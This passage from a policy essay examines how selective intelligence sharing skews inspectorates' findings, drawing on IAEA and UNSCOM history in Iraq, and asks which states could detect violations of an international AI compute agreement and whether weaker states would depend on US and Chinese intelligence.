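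An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows what selective sharing does to an inspectorate's findings. Suppose that inspectors would find a given violation by themselves with probability 0.2, and that one government also supplies intelligence. It passes on a tip about a real violation with probability 0.6 if the violator is a rival and 0.05 if the violator is an ally. Assume that every such tip leads to a finding, that the tips and the inspectors' own discoveries are independent, and that nobody accuses an honest state. A violation stays hidden only if the inspectors miss it and the supplier says nothing, so the chance of detection is:

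- for a rival, 1 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.68
- for an ally, 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24

If ten of 100 rivals and ten of 100 allies cheat, the inspectors will expose about seven rivals and two allies. Anyone who counted the findings would think that rivals cheat about three times as often as allies, although the true rates are equal.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of compliance for an ally than for a rival. Before any inspection, each state has a 10 per cent chance of cheating. The probability that a rival cheats and escapes detection is 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032, and the probability that it is honest is 0.9. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating falls to 0.032 / 0.932, or about 3.4 per cent. For an ally, the figures are 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076 and 0.076 / 0.976, or about 7.8 per cent. A clean inspection therefore reduces the estimated chance of cheating by about two-thirds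 for a rival but by less than a quarter for an ally.

Every finding in this example is correct, and the inspectors treat all states alike. The imbalance comes entirely from what the supplier tells them. Carnegie and Carson similarly distinguish an organisation's reputation for analysing information fairly from the balance of the information it receives. They think the reputation can survive an unbalanced supply, partly because outsiders do not know what governments have withheld. Even if they are right, this does little to help a state that relies on the inspectorate's record. An ally of the main supplier could also realise that it has a good chance of getting away with cheating, which might make it more likely to try.

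### False leads on Iraq

The calculation included no false accusations. Suppose the supplier also sends a false tip about one honest rival in ten. Among 100 rivals, the ten that cheat produce six true tips on average, while the 90 honest states produce nine false ones. Most of the tips are wrong, even though the supplier's sources are right about nine honest states out of ten. An inspectorate has to expect many false leads when violations are rare.

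In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA looked there for nuclear work, while UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by former IAEA head Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Blix later said that his inspectors had gone to many sites that intelligence services had suggested, but had found something at only three, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

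The US government also said that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. IAEA staff traced the purchases, interviewed Iraqi engineers and examined designs. They concluded that the tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets, which Iraq had been trying to copy for years. Specialists at the US Department of Energy had already doubted that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

The best-known false lead was a set of papers on a supposed deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium oxide a year. A man with ties to Italian military intelligence offered the papers to a journalist, who took copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. In December the State Department publicly accused Iraq of hiding efforts to get uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked for the evidence and received copies on 4 February 2003.

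Agency staff compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister since 1989. Another, supposedly from the president, cited a 1965 constitution, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic.

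British officials said their own claim about Iraq and African uranium had other sources, and an official review in London in 2004 called it well founded. But the American-led team that searched Iraq after the war found no evidence that the country had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

According to Hibbs, ElBaradei and the agency won the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize partly because of his judgement on Iraq. The agency had publicly contradicted its largest contributor and had been right. But the forgers of the Niger papers had made mistakes that anyone with access to public records could find, and a careful forgery would have been harder to expose.

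### Spying through UNSCOM

Governments can also misuse an inspectorate to collect intelligence for themselves. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles since 1991, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. By the mid-1990s, UNSCOM suspected that Iraqi security units were moving documents and equipment just before inspectors arrived. In 1996, it began intercepting the units' radio messages with American, British and Israeli help.

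That eavesdropping served the inspections. In early 1999, however, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also hidden antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used them to listen to the Iraqi military without telling the commission's leaders. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included security organisations that the inspectors had been studying.

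For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse for obstructing them, and the reports showed that the accusation was partly true. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. It would probably have done so after the air strikes anyway, but the reports made its refusal easier to defend. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Blix insisted that intelligence should go from governments to the inspectors and never the other way.

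A rule like that can stop an inspector from passing secrets to a government, but a government can still send a tip, watch where the inspectors go and read what they report. It then learns whether its source was right, while the inspectorate pays for the inspection.

### The Russian objections

Governments had argued about intelligence at the IAEA long before Russia raised the matter in 2012. In December 1991 Blix, then Director General, proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him should receive tips and advise him whether to use them. He also wanted all members to report what they knew about violations. Without outside information, he said, the agency in Iraq would have been a "paper tiger". *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), an article by two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, says that Western governments agreed. The Group of 77, which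 represents developing countries, feared that the agency would become another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. In February 1992 the Board confirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information but did not act on Blix's call for members to report what they knew. The secretariat went on to use tips, although members had not agreed how it should handle them.

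By 2012 Russia had complaints of its own. Hibbs reported that it had disliked how the agency handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. American intelligence had also surprised Russia in 2009 by revealing a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow.

Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative on the Board, set out the objections at a safeguards symposium in October 2014. Jenkins quotes him at length in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. Berdennikov said that the secretariat alone decided which information to trust and that nothing guaranteed the information was accurate or authentic. He said that if the secretariat used information its inspectors had not collected, it should disclose where the information came from and defend it in an open discussion at the Board. He also said the accused state should be able to defend itself publicly.

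The secretariat had partly answered this two months earlier by describing how its staff test third-party information. Yukiya Amano gave a similar answer in October 2018, after Benjamin Netanyahu accused the agency of ignoring the seized archive. He said the agency used all relevant information but took none of it "at face value", and sent inspectors only where they were needed.

This reply largely answers the concern about false information. A description of a procedure is weak evidence that staff follow it, but the agency's record is stronger. The agency rejected the Niger papers, and in 2015 it downgraded its own evidence on Iranian work with neutron sources. Amano's refusal to act at once on Netanyahu's demands also suggests that a state that supplies intelligence cannot simply order an inspection.

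Berdennikov's demand that the secretariat disclose its sources goes too far. If suppliers knew that the agency would name them and explain where their intelligence came from, many would stop supplying it. This would mainly help states whose violations only secret intelligence could reveal. Maslov and Ustinov more moderately want the secretariat to use third-party information, especially in its conclusions, only if it is ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. They complain that Western governments dismiss this as "micromanagement".

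The Western reply is fair when the secretariat is only deciding which questions to ask or which sites to visit, because inspectors visit a site to find out whether an unproven lead is true. The reply is much less convincing when the Board is about to find a state in non-compliance, because members then have to vote on the evidence. The agency has come close to meeting the Russian standard at this stage before. It showed the Board satellite photographs of the North Korean waste sites in 1993, and in its 2011 report on Syria it explained the evidence for the reactor point by point.

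### Objections from former officials

Some of the same criticism has come from Tariq Rauf, a former Canadian diplomat, and Robert Kelley, a former US nuclear weapons scientist, who both served in the agency's secretariat after 2003. In a joint assessment written after the 2015 nuclear deal, which Jenkins quotes, they described how intelligence usually arrives. A government gives a file to an assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of safeguards, or it invites officials to a closed briefing at its embassy. The agency had no established process for showing the material to the accused state or to the Board. Rauf and Kelley also warned that the agency must not become a "feedback loop" that tells intelligence services whether their information is right.

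They recommended learning from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under its rules, a state that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection" of the suspect site. The accuser presents its case to the organisation's Executive Council, which can stop the inspection, and the accused can reply. This is fairer to the accused, but the accuser still faces the original dilemma because it must argue its case before dozens of governments. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

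Rauf returned to the subject in March 2026, when Gevorgyan (2026) interviewed him in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*. He said that states supplying intelligence often forbid the agency to share it with the accused state and insist on remaining anonymous, and that "by definition" the agency cannot independently verify intelligence. That last claim is too strong, since the agency exposed the Niger forgeries by itself and collected its own evidence in Syria. But Rauf accepted that intelligence can justify questions, provided the agency finds additional evidence before it goes further. This is close to what the secretariat says it does, so the two sides disagree less about corroboration than their language suggests.

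The complaint about hidden evidence is harder to answer. The secretariat approaches the accused state first, but it can show only what the supplier of the intelligence allows. Acton thought governments could make intelligence sharing less controversial. He is probably right that verification needs shared intelligence, but that does not make the procedure fair to a state that has to answer documents it cannot read.

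The secrecy of the original tip matters much less once inspectors have evidence of their own, as they did in Syria. The secretariat's reply fails when the case depends mainly on documents, as it does for much of the "alleged studies" on Iran. Board members then have to trust the staff's judgement of papers that neither the board nor the accused state has fully seen.

Jenkins, British ambassador to the agency from 2001 to 2006, thought it reasonable to doubt those papers. He repeated the journalist Gareth Porter's claim that German intelligence had obtained them from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group that would gain from incriminating the government. He also pointed out that several Western governments and Israel had a motive in late 2007 to produce more evidence, because ElBaradei was close to settling his remaining questions about Iran. Jenkins conceded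 that there was no proof of fabrication. Such motives are a reason to check the papers carefully, but the agency's final assessment of 2015 and the archive that Israel later seized both supported the general picture of a weapons programme.

Corroboration would not solve another problem Rauf raised, the agency's perceived closeness to the United States, which pays about a quarter of its regular budget and makes large voluntary contributions. He said that Amano had seemed closer to the United States than ElBaradei had, and that such a perception is hard to remove. In his view, the agency's standing has recovered considerably under Rafael Grossi. The American share of the budget did not stop ElBaradei from contradicting Washington in 2003, so money does not determine the agency's conclusions, but it may affect how readily other governments believe them.

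In their replies, Amano, the secretariat and Acton do not address violations that states supplying intelligence choose not to report. Agency staff can test every tip carefully and still hear far more about Iran than about an American ally. The Statute invites all members to send information, so Russia and China could report on American allies if they wished, but most other members lack the means.

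## What could national intelligence detect under an AI agreement, and which states could collect it?

Most states cannot discover secret nuclear work abroad. Whether they could discover violations of an AI agreement depends on how visible the violations are from outside. No verified AI agreement exists, and intelligence agencies do not publish what they can detect, so the evidence comes from draft treaties and from estimates by researchers outside government.

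Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, and require states to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. The ban would have ruled out the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU* are less strict and would allow runs of up to 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

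The MIRI draft repeats the 1972 promises not to interfere with another party's national technical means or hide from them, but it defines the term to include cyber collection. That would make the promises hard to apply, because a state interferes with foreign hackers every time it fixes a security flaw, whereas its normal business does not interfere with satellites. The draft protects only collection that is consistent with international law, but lawyers disagree about how far the law permits spying through computers.

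In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. They are:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
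- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Unlike the technical layers, which need the inspected state's cooperation and years of further engineering, national intelligence already exists and can work without the target's consent. But Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness "unclear" and note that third parties would find it hard to check. They place satellite and aerial images below all six layers, as a supplement, because a determined state could defeat such imaging.

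That ranking differs from the record of arms control, in which satellites supplied much of the evidence of compliance. The negotiators of 1972 chose to count missile silos because satellites could photograph them, whereas an AI agreement would limit things that are indoors, some of which are software.

### A large undeclared data centre

The most visible violation would be a big data centre that a state had not declared. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but servers also power ordinary processors, memory and fans, so Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.28 kW per chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that real jobs use about 80 per cent of this and that cooling adds roughly another 60 per cent. That brings the total to about 1.6 kW per chip (1.28 × 0.8 × 1.6), so 10,000 chips draw about 16 megawatts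 (MW), as much as 13,000 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten put the figure at 10 MW, mostly because they count cooling differently.

The power a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually makes the building recognisable from the air. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but needs a bank of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. An analyst can therefore look for a small building with far more cooling than is normal for its size, as well as for substations and power lines.

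Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal facilities above 10 MW and do much worse below that. They base this on an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer tested on known data centres. The classifier recognised all those above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. A test on known buildings is also weak evidence of how well satellites would work when searching a whole country, or when owners have disguised a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. However, intelligence agencies could also detect more than the classifier did, since they have better images than Clymer had and can combine them with other sources.

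Scher and colleagues reach a similar view. They think clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They say it is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 would be to find, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The two assessments are not independent, because Koopmanschap and Barten based their analysis partly on the MIRI draft.

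A suspicious building may also turn out to be something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, most of which a treaty would presumably allow once their owners declared them. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in its own country, some with far more than 10 MW. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres. It showed activity in the mine's cooling systems and substations. Such an image is good evidence that a site is running, but it cannot show whether the machines inside are mining bitcoin or training a model. To learn that, somebody has to go in, or a government has to use intercepts, agents or cyber intelligence.

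Investigators can also find large sites through builders, suppliers and company accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It had located the buildings that held only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips without a known owner, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

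### A small cluster

A smaller cluster is harder to find and takes longer to do anything forbidden. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. At half that rate, 16 chips perform 16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They reach 10²² FLOP in 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, which is 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP in 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. The same calculation for other sizes, with power at 1.6 kW per chip, gives:

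| H100s | Power, with cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of detection, in the view of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 MW | 2.8 hours | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 160 kW | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 26 kW | 2 years | Challenging |

Under the MIRI limit, a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in 12 days, and a foreign government might never learn that the cluster existed. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster would need 32 years to reach it. Parshall calculates that finishing a run of that size in two years would take about 20,000 H100s. They would draw 32 MW, which is well within what satellites can detect. What a treaty's parties can verify therefore depends as much on the threshold as on the quality of their satellites.

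However, a generous limit would not stay verifiable for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in a little over four years. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the air-cooled chillers visible outside a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents are like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. They consider electricity records little better for detecting a cluster of 100, because its load does not stand out among those of mid-size businesses.

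Parshall is more optimistic, because electricity records show when a customer uses power as well as how much. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 households. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, but most use much less at night, while a training cluster runs day and night. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kW, only six used power as steadily. Utilities already use electricity records to find hidden activity. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and found cannabis growers stealing about as much power per site as 16 chips would use. It cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

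Parshall's argument is convincing for a cluster with its own meter. If a cluster shares a meter with a much larger customer, officials cannot find it in the records and have to inspect the possible sites. Parshall estimates that in many cases this would take about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors make, some 30,000 a year.

All of these methods depend on the country where the chips are, because its utilities own the records and its officials would make the visits. A foreign intelligence agency can photograph a building from orbit without permission, but it can get another country's electricity records only if that country hands them over or the agency breaks into the utility's computers. If the host government runs the secret cluster itself, the records it hands over are weak evidence. Parshall's method would therefore work much better for a government looking for private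 violators at home than for one checking a rival.

Governments can also look for small clusters through sales records and smuggling investigations. Epoch AI cites a case in which American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. American authorities have also put location trackers in some shipments under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The United States can do this partly because Nvidia and many server makers are American companies, subject to American courts. Few other governments can demand these companies' records or inspect their shipments.

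### A forbidden workload in a declared data centre

A state might also use a declared data centre for something the agreement bans, and the building would look the same from orbit. In a centre with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of the chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days while the rest did permitted work, and the centre's total power use would change too little to stand out.

Power measurements are more useful for training runs that occupy most of a site. Training draws power in a different pattern from inference, the everyday use of a finished model, and Parshall cites research that told the two apart using readings from a facility's electricity meter. Baker and colleagues consider such methods too coarse to show whether a particular training run breaks a rule. The meter also belongs to the operator or the utility, so a foreign government would again need cooperation or access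 to the computers.

Ordinary interception would probably reveal little. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, and the traffic leaving it is modest and irregular. A signals agency would learn more by intercepting staff and managers' communications. Cyber intelligence could obtain the training code, the finished model or the logs that record each job. It comes closer than any other remote method to providing direct evidence of this violation.

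A stolen training log is hard to authenticate because independent experts would have no separate record of the run, whereas they could recalculate Soviet nuclear test yields from their own seismic records. Publishing the log also usually ends the access used to obtain it.

People who work on a forbidden run could also reveal it by talking to a foreign service, reporting a violation or giving something away in an interview. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting many of those who built and maintained the data centres. But these were commercial projects, and a government that intended to break a treaty would use fewer people and watch them more closely. AI now does much of the programming in leading laboratories, so fewer people will probably have to know about a project in future.

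### Forbidden research

An agreement might also ban some research, since better algorithms would let a state get more from the chips it was allowed to keep. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, lists 28 ways to verify compliance with such a ban. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computing in a day and a half, drawing about 13 kW. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

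Researchers often need large experiments because many ideas that work in small tests fail in bigger ones, and larger experiments are easier to notice. Scher therefore expects that anyone trying to improve on the most advanced systems would have to use more chips and run a greater risk of discovery. That seems right for much current research, but it would not help detect a new approach that needed few chips from the start.

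Intelligence agencies would have to concentrate on people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Governments could track where they work, intercept their communications, look for payments for rented chips and recruit some of them as sources. Governments could also monitor what researchers publish and notice when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, while reading journals in a library, that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

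This method would also weaken if AI systems did most of the research, because they are easy to copy and have no careers to follow. Even with a full record of an experiment, governments might disagree about whether it was forbidden, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Scher leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Without a precise rule, an intercepted research plan would be harder to judge than a 300-kiloton explosion.

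### Which states can collect the evidence?

The United States has the largest and probably the most capable fleet of imaging satellites. China is second and is expanding quickly, with military satellites and a large commercial constellation called Jilin-1. Russia, France, Israel, India, Japan, Germany, Italy and South Korea have smaller high-resolution fleets that use cameras, radar or both. Most other governments buy images or get them from an ally.

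Public satellite inventories are a poor guide to these differences. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' database for May 2023, more than 5,000 of roughly 7,500 working satellites were American, but most of those were SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which carry internet traffic. A count of imaging satellites is more useful but does not show how sharp their pictures are, how often they pass over a site or how many analysts study the results. Governments keep most of this secret for their best satellites.

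There is no comparable inventory of signals intelligence capabilities. The United States shares much of its work with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which gives the five countries listening posts around the world. American technology companies also carry much of the world's data. China and Russia collect worldwide from satellites, ships and embassies, though they have fewer bases abroad. France has its own, smaller global system. Most other states listen mainly to their neighbours.

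Researchers have tried to rank countries by cyber power. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London, assessed 15 countries and put the United States alone in its top tier, with Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, Israel and Russia in the second. In 2022 Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 30 countries. The United States, China and Russia came first, second and third, Vietnam came eighth, and Israel was not in the top ten. Few specialists would say that Vietnam has better hackers than Israel, but the Harvard index combined intelligence with other aims, such as defence, and took account of governments' stated intentions. Both rankings relied on public evidence, so they could underrate a country whose intelligence services kept their successes secret. They also predate changes that AI has made to how people find and exploit security flaws.

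AI could narrow some of these gaps. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap and accessible. A small state could then translate and sort intercepts that it now lacks the staff to read. But AI cannot give it a satellite or a tap on an undersea cable, and the states with the best models will probably benefit first. The essay also expects AI to produce vast amounts of disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more valuable.

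Strong intelligence agencies are not necessarily good at monitoring AI computing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize" their own means of doing this, which suggests it does not think they have finished.

Governments can also get evidence through their companies. Weijers, Veld and Baker compiled data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The US government may be able to demand information from those companies about their foreign sites. China presumably has similar power over Chinese companies abroad. The 48 per cent figure is an initial estimate from public data and does not cover secret government sites, which a foreign company would be unlikely to run.

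### How far does commercial imagery close the gap?

A state without satellites can now buy images of much of what only the superpowers could photograph in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can identify the main halls, backup generators, substations and cooling equipment, and can track construction through a series of images. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced, but they could not show the chips inside.

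At $15 per square kilometre, checking a known site is far cheaper than searching for an unknown one. A picture of a 25-square-kilometre area costs $375, while one complete set of pictures of China would cost about $144 million and would go out of date as builders started new sites. A large buyer would surely get a discount, and could skip mountains and desert at some risk. But a small state would still need a tip from someone else, or luck, to know where to look.

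Public researchers also search for data centres. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images and permits. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that it may miss obscure sites, that sites under 100 MW could together hold a great deal of computing power, and that it often cannot tell who uses a site. The Federation of American Scientists' study also concentrates on large sites, of at least 50 to 100 MW. At 1.6 kW per chip, a site that size holds about 30,000 to 60,000 H100s, several times as many as the 10,000-chip sites that intelligence services can probably find. Permits and news reports are easier to get in the United States than in China, so public tracking exposes open countries more than closed ones.

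Governments can restrict what these companies sell. The United States licenses its commercial satellites and can order operators to limit collection for national security. In 2001, while it was bombing Afghanistan, it instead bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of the country. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images, mainly from Maxar (since renamed Vantor), that it received through an American government programme. The suspension lasted only days, but it showed that a country at war could lose this source because of a political dispute with Washington. A buyer can turn to European or Asian companies, but their governments can also restrict sales. Using suppliers in several countries reduces the risk of losing access, and a state keeps the images it has already bought.

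### Does low visibility favour the strongest services?

Almost any government can afford a photograph of a large data centre, but the clearest evidence of a forbidden training run is in files and private conversations. So it seems that the harder a violation is to see, the more an agreement would depend on the kinds of intelligence that the fewest states can collect.

The argument that a few states would hold most of the evidence is most convincing for a forbidden run in a declared data centre. Photographs are nearly useless there, and the best remote evidence comes from cyber intelligence, in which a few states are far ahead. The argument is less convincing for small clusters, because the best evidence is in electricity and sales records. A state with excellent satellites and hackers may still learn less about these clusters from abroad than an ordinary utility company knows about its customers.

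States with strong intelligence services may have almost no advantage in detecting small-scale research, because even they would miss most of it. If the best service detected 2 per cent of such projects and a weak one detected none, the strong state would have little more assurance than the weak one. Unequal intelligence matters most for violations that a good service can often detect and an average one cannot.

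Human sources are also available to more states than satellites or cyber tools are. Israel, a small country, had the agents to take Iran's nuclear archive, and a disgruntled engineer can approach any country's embassy. But rich states can offer informants incentives that few other governments could match. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on an American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.

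The strongest states also gain from having several methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that no single method is foolproof and recommends combining them. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites, intercepts and agents each have an independent 30 per cent chance of revealing a certain violation. A state with all three then has a 66 per cent chance of detecting it (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 per cent for a state with only one. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a government that guards one kind of secret well tends to guard the others too.

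The United States and China are both strong in every method, so they might reach the rough parity that made the treaties of 1972 acceptable. The United States has more allies and more power over the companies that make chips and run data centres, while China benefits from how much American employees, newspapers and courts disclose. Other states would have to rely on one of the two, or on an inspectorate, for much of their information. They could buy their own photographs to check an accusation about a large building, but they would have nothing to compare with an accusation about a training run that rested on stolen files.

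## Would weaker states have to take stronger states' word on AI compliance?

If the United States used stolen files to accuse a Chinese laboratory of breaking an AI agreement, Brazil or Kenya would have to decide whether to believe the accusation without being able to gather the same intelligence themselves. The United States and China would also choose which violations to reveal, and when. Weaker states would have accepted limits on their AI industries and opened their own data centres to inspectors in return for assurances they could not check.

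One reply is that weaker states already depend on stronger ones for most of what they know about secret AI work abroad, and an agreement would add declarations and inspections that do not exist today. A state that fears dangerous AI would also benefit if the United States and China restrained each other, even if it never saw the evidence. Both points favor a monitored agreement over none, but they do not show that a weaker state could rely on what stronger states told it.

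Baker and colleagues concede that checking compliance through intelligence may be more feasible for some parties than for others, but argue that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third state might trust the United States to check China's compliance and enforce the rules, because both would serve American interests. It might also trust China to watch the United States, because that would serve Chinese interests.

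### Trusting one rival to watch another

To rely on American intelligence about China's compliance, a third state has to be able to draw conclusions from both American silence and American accusations. A strong state's silence about a rival is more reassuring than its silence about an ally, because it has a motive to expose a rival's violations. But its accusations against a rival are less reliable than those against an ally, because it also has a motive to exaggerate a rival's doubtful violations.

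Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that one state in ten cheats. A strong state exposes a cheating rival with probability 0.6, but it also wrongly accuses one honest rival in ten. It exposes a cheating ally with probability 0.05 and never accuses an honest one. If it says nothing about a rival, the chance that the rival is cheating is (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 4.7 per cent. If it accuses the rival, the chance is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 40 per cent. The same method gives the other figures:

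| Suspect | Chance of cheating if the strong state is silent | Chance of cheating if it accuses |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival | 4.7% | 40% |
| Its ally | 9.5% | 100% |
| Itself | 10% | It never does |
| A rival whose breaches it tolerates | 10% | It never does |

Baker and colleagues are largely right about silence when the suspect is a rival. The United States would search hard for Chinese violations and would usually gain from exposing one. It might still wait to protect its sources or finish a negotiation. It did not publicly accuse Russia over the 9M729 missile until 2014, although it later said the test flights had begun in the late 2000s. A delay like that would make an AI accusation nearly useless, since 1,000 H100s could take just 12 days to finish a training run banned by the MIRI draft. Daley points out that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden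 run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

American interests in enforcement may also differ from a third state's. Washington could overlook a Chinese breach in exchange for a trade concession, or respond with sabotage that spreads to other countries' networks.

If the violator were an American ally, Washington would probably press it in private, as it did with Taiwan in 1988. A third state would then depend on China to expose the violation. In principle, each power could expose violations by the other's allies, but China would need good access to the ally's secrets, and the third state would have to believe China over an American denial. Both powers might also be unwilling to offend a country that is on good terms with each of them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, hosts large data centres built with American companies and has close ties with China.

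If the United States broke the agreement, other states would have to learn of it from China, or from American journalists and whistleblowers. China would have a strong motive to look for violations, but its best evidence would probably come from hacking. Washington could call the stolen files forgeries, as Iran did with the documents about its nuclear programme, and governments that rely on American protection might prefer to accept that claim. If China broke the agreement, other states would have to rely on American evidence that Beijing could dispute, with less help from journalists.

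Trust by rivalry fails completely if the two powers tolerate each other's breaches. The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. In January 1965 the Soviet Union set off a large nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan to dig a reservoir, and debris drifted as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation but let the matter drop, probably in part because it had its own plans to dig with nuclear explosives. Japan had also detected the debris, so at least one other government had its own evidence. Other governments might have no such evidence of a secret training run. An outsider who expected the rivals to expose each other would be wrongly reassured by their silence. In the example above, the outsider would put the chance of cheating at 4.7 per cent when it was still 10 per cent.

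### What MIRI's Article X would give the two powers

The MIRI draft treaty would write this dependence on the United States and China into law. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes the main decisions and supervises an inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Article X, which covers national technical means (NTM), makes the parties' own intelligence a main source of information for the CTB. The CTB would have to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Article X gives other parties no such right.

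Scher and colleagues justify this mainly by the balance of power. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement could work without them, and each would insist on checking compliance through its own analysis. Two national efforts also provide a backup if the CTB misses something. They consider it unprecedented to give an international body enough intelligence capability of its own to reassure states, and unnecessary because superintelligence would threaten every state and so give each a reason to watch. They also argue that a small Council could change the rules quickly, and they allow for other powerful states to join.

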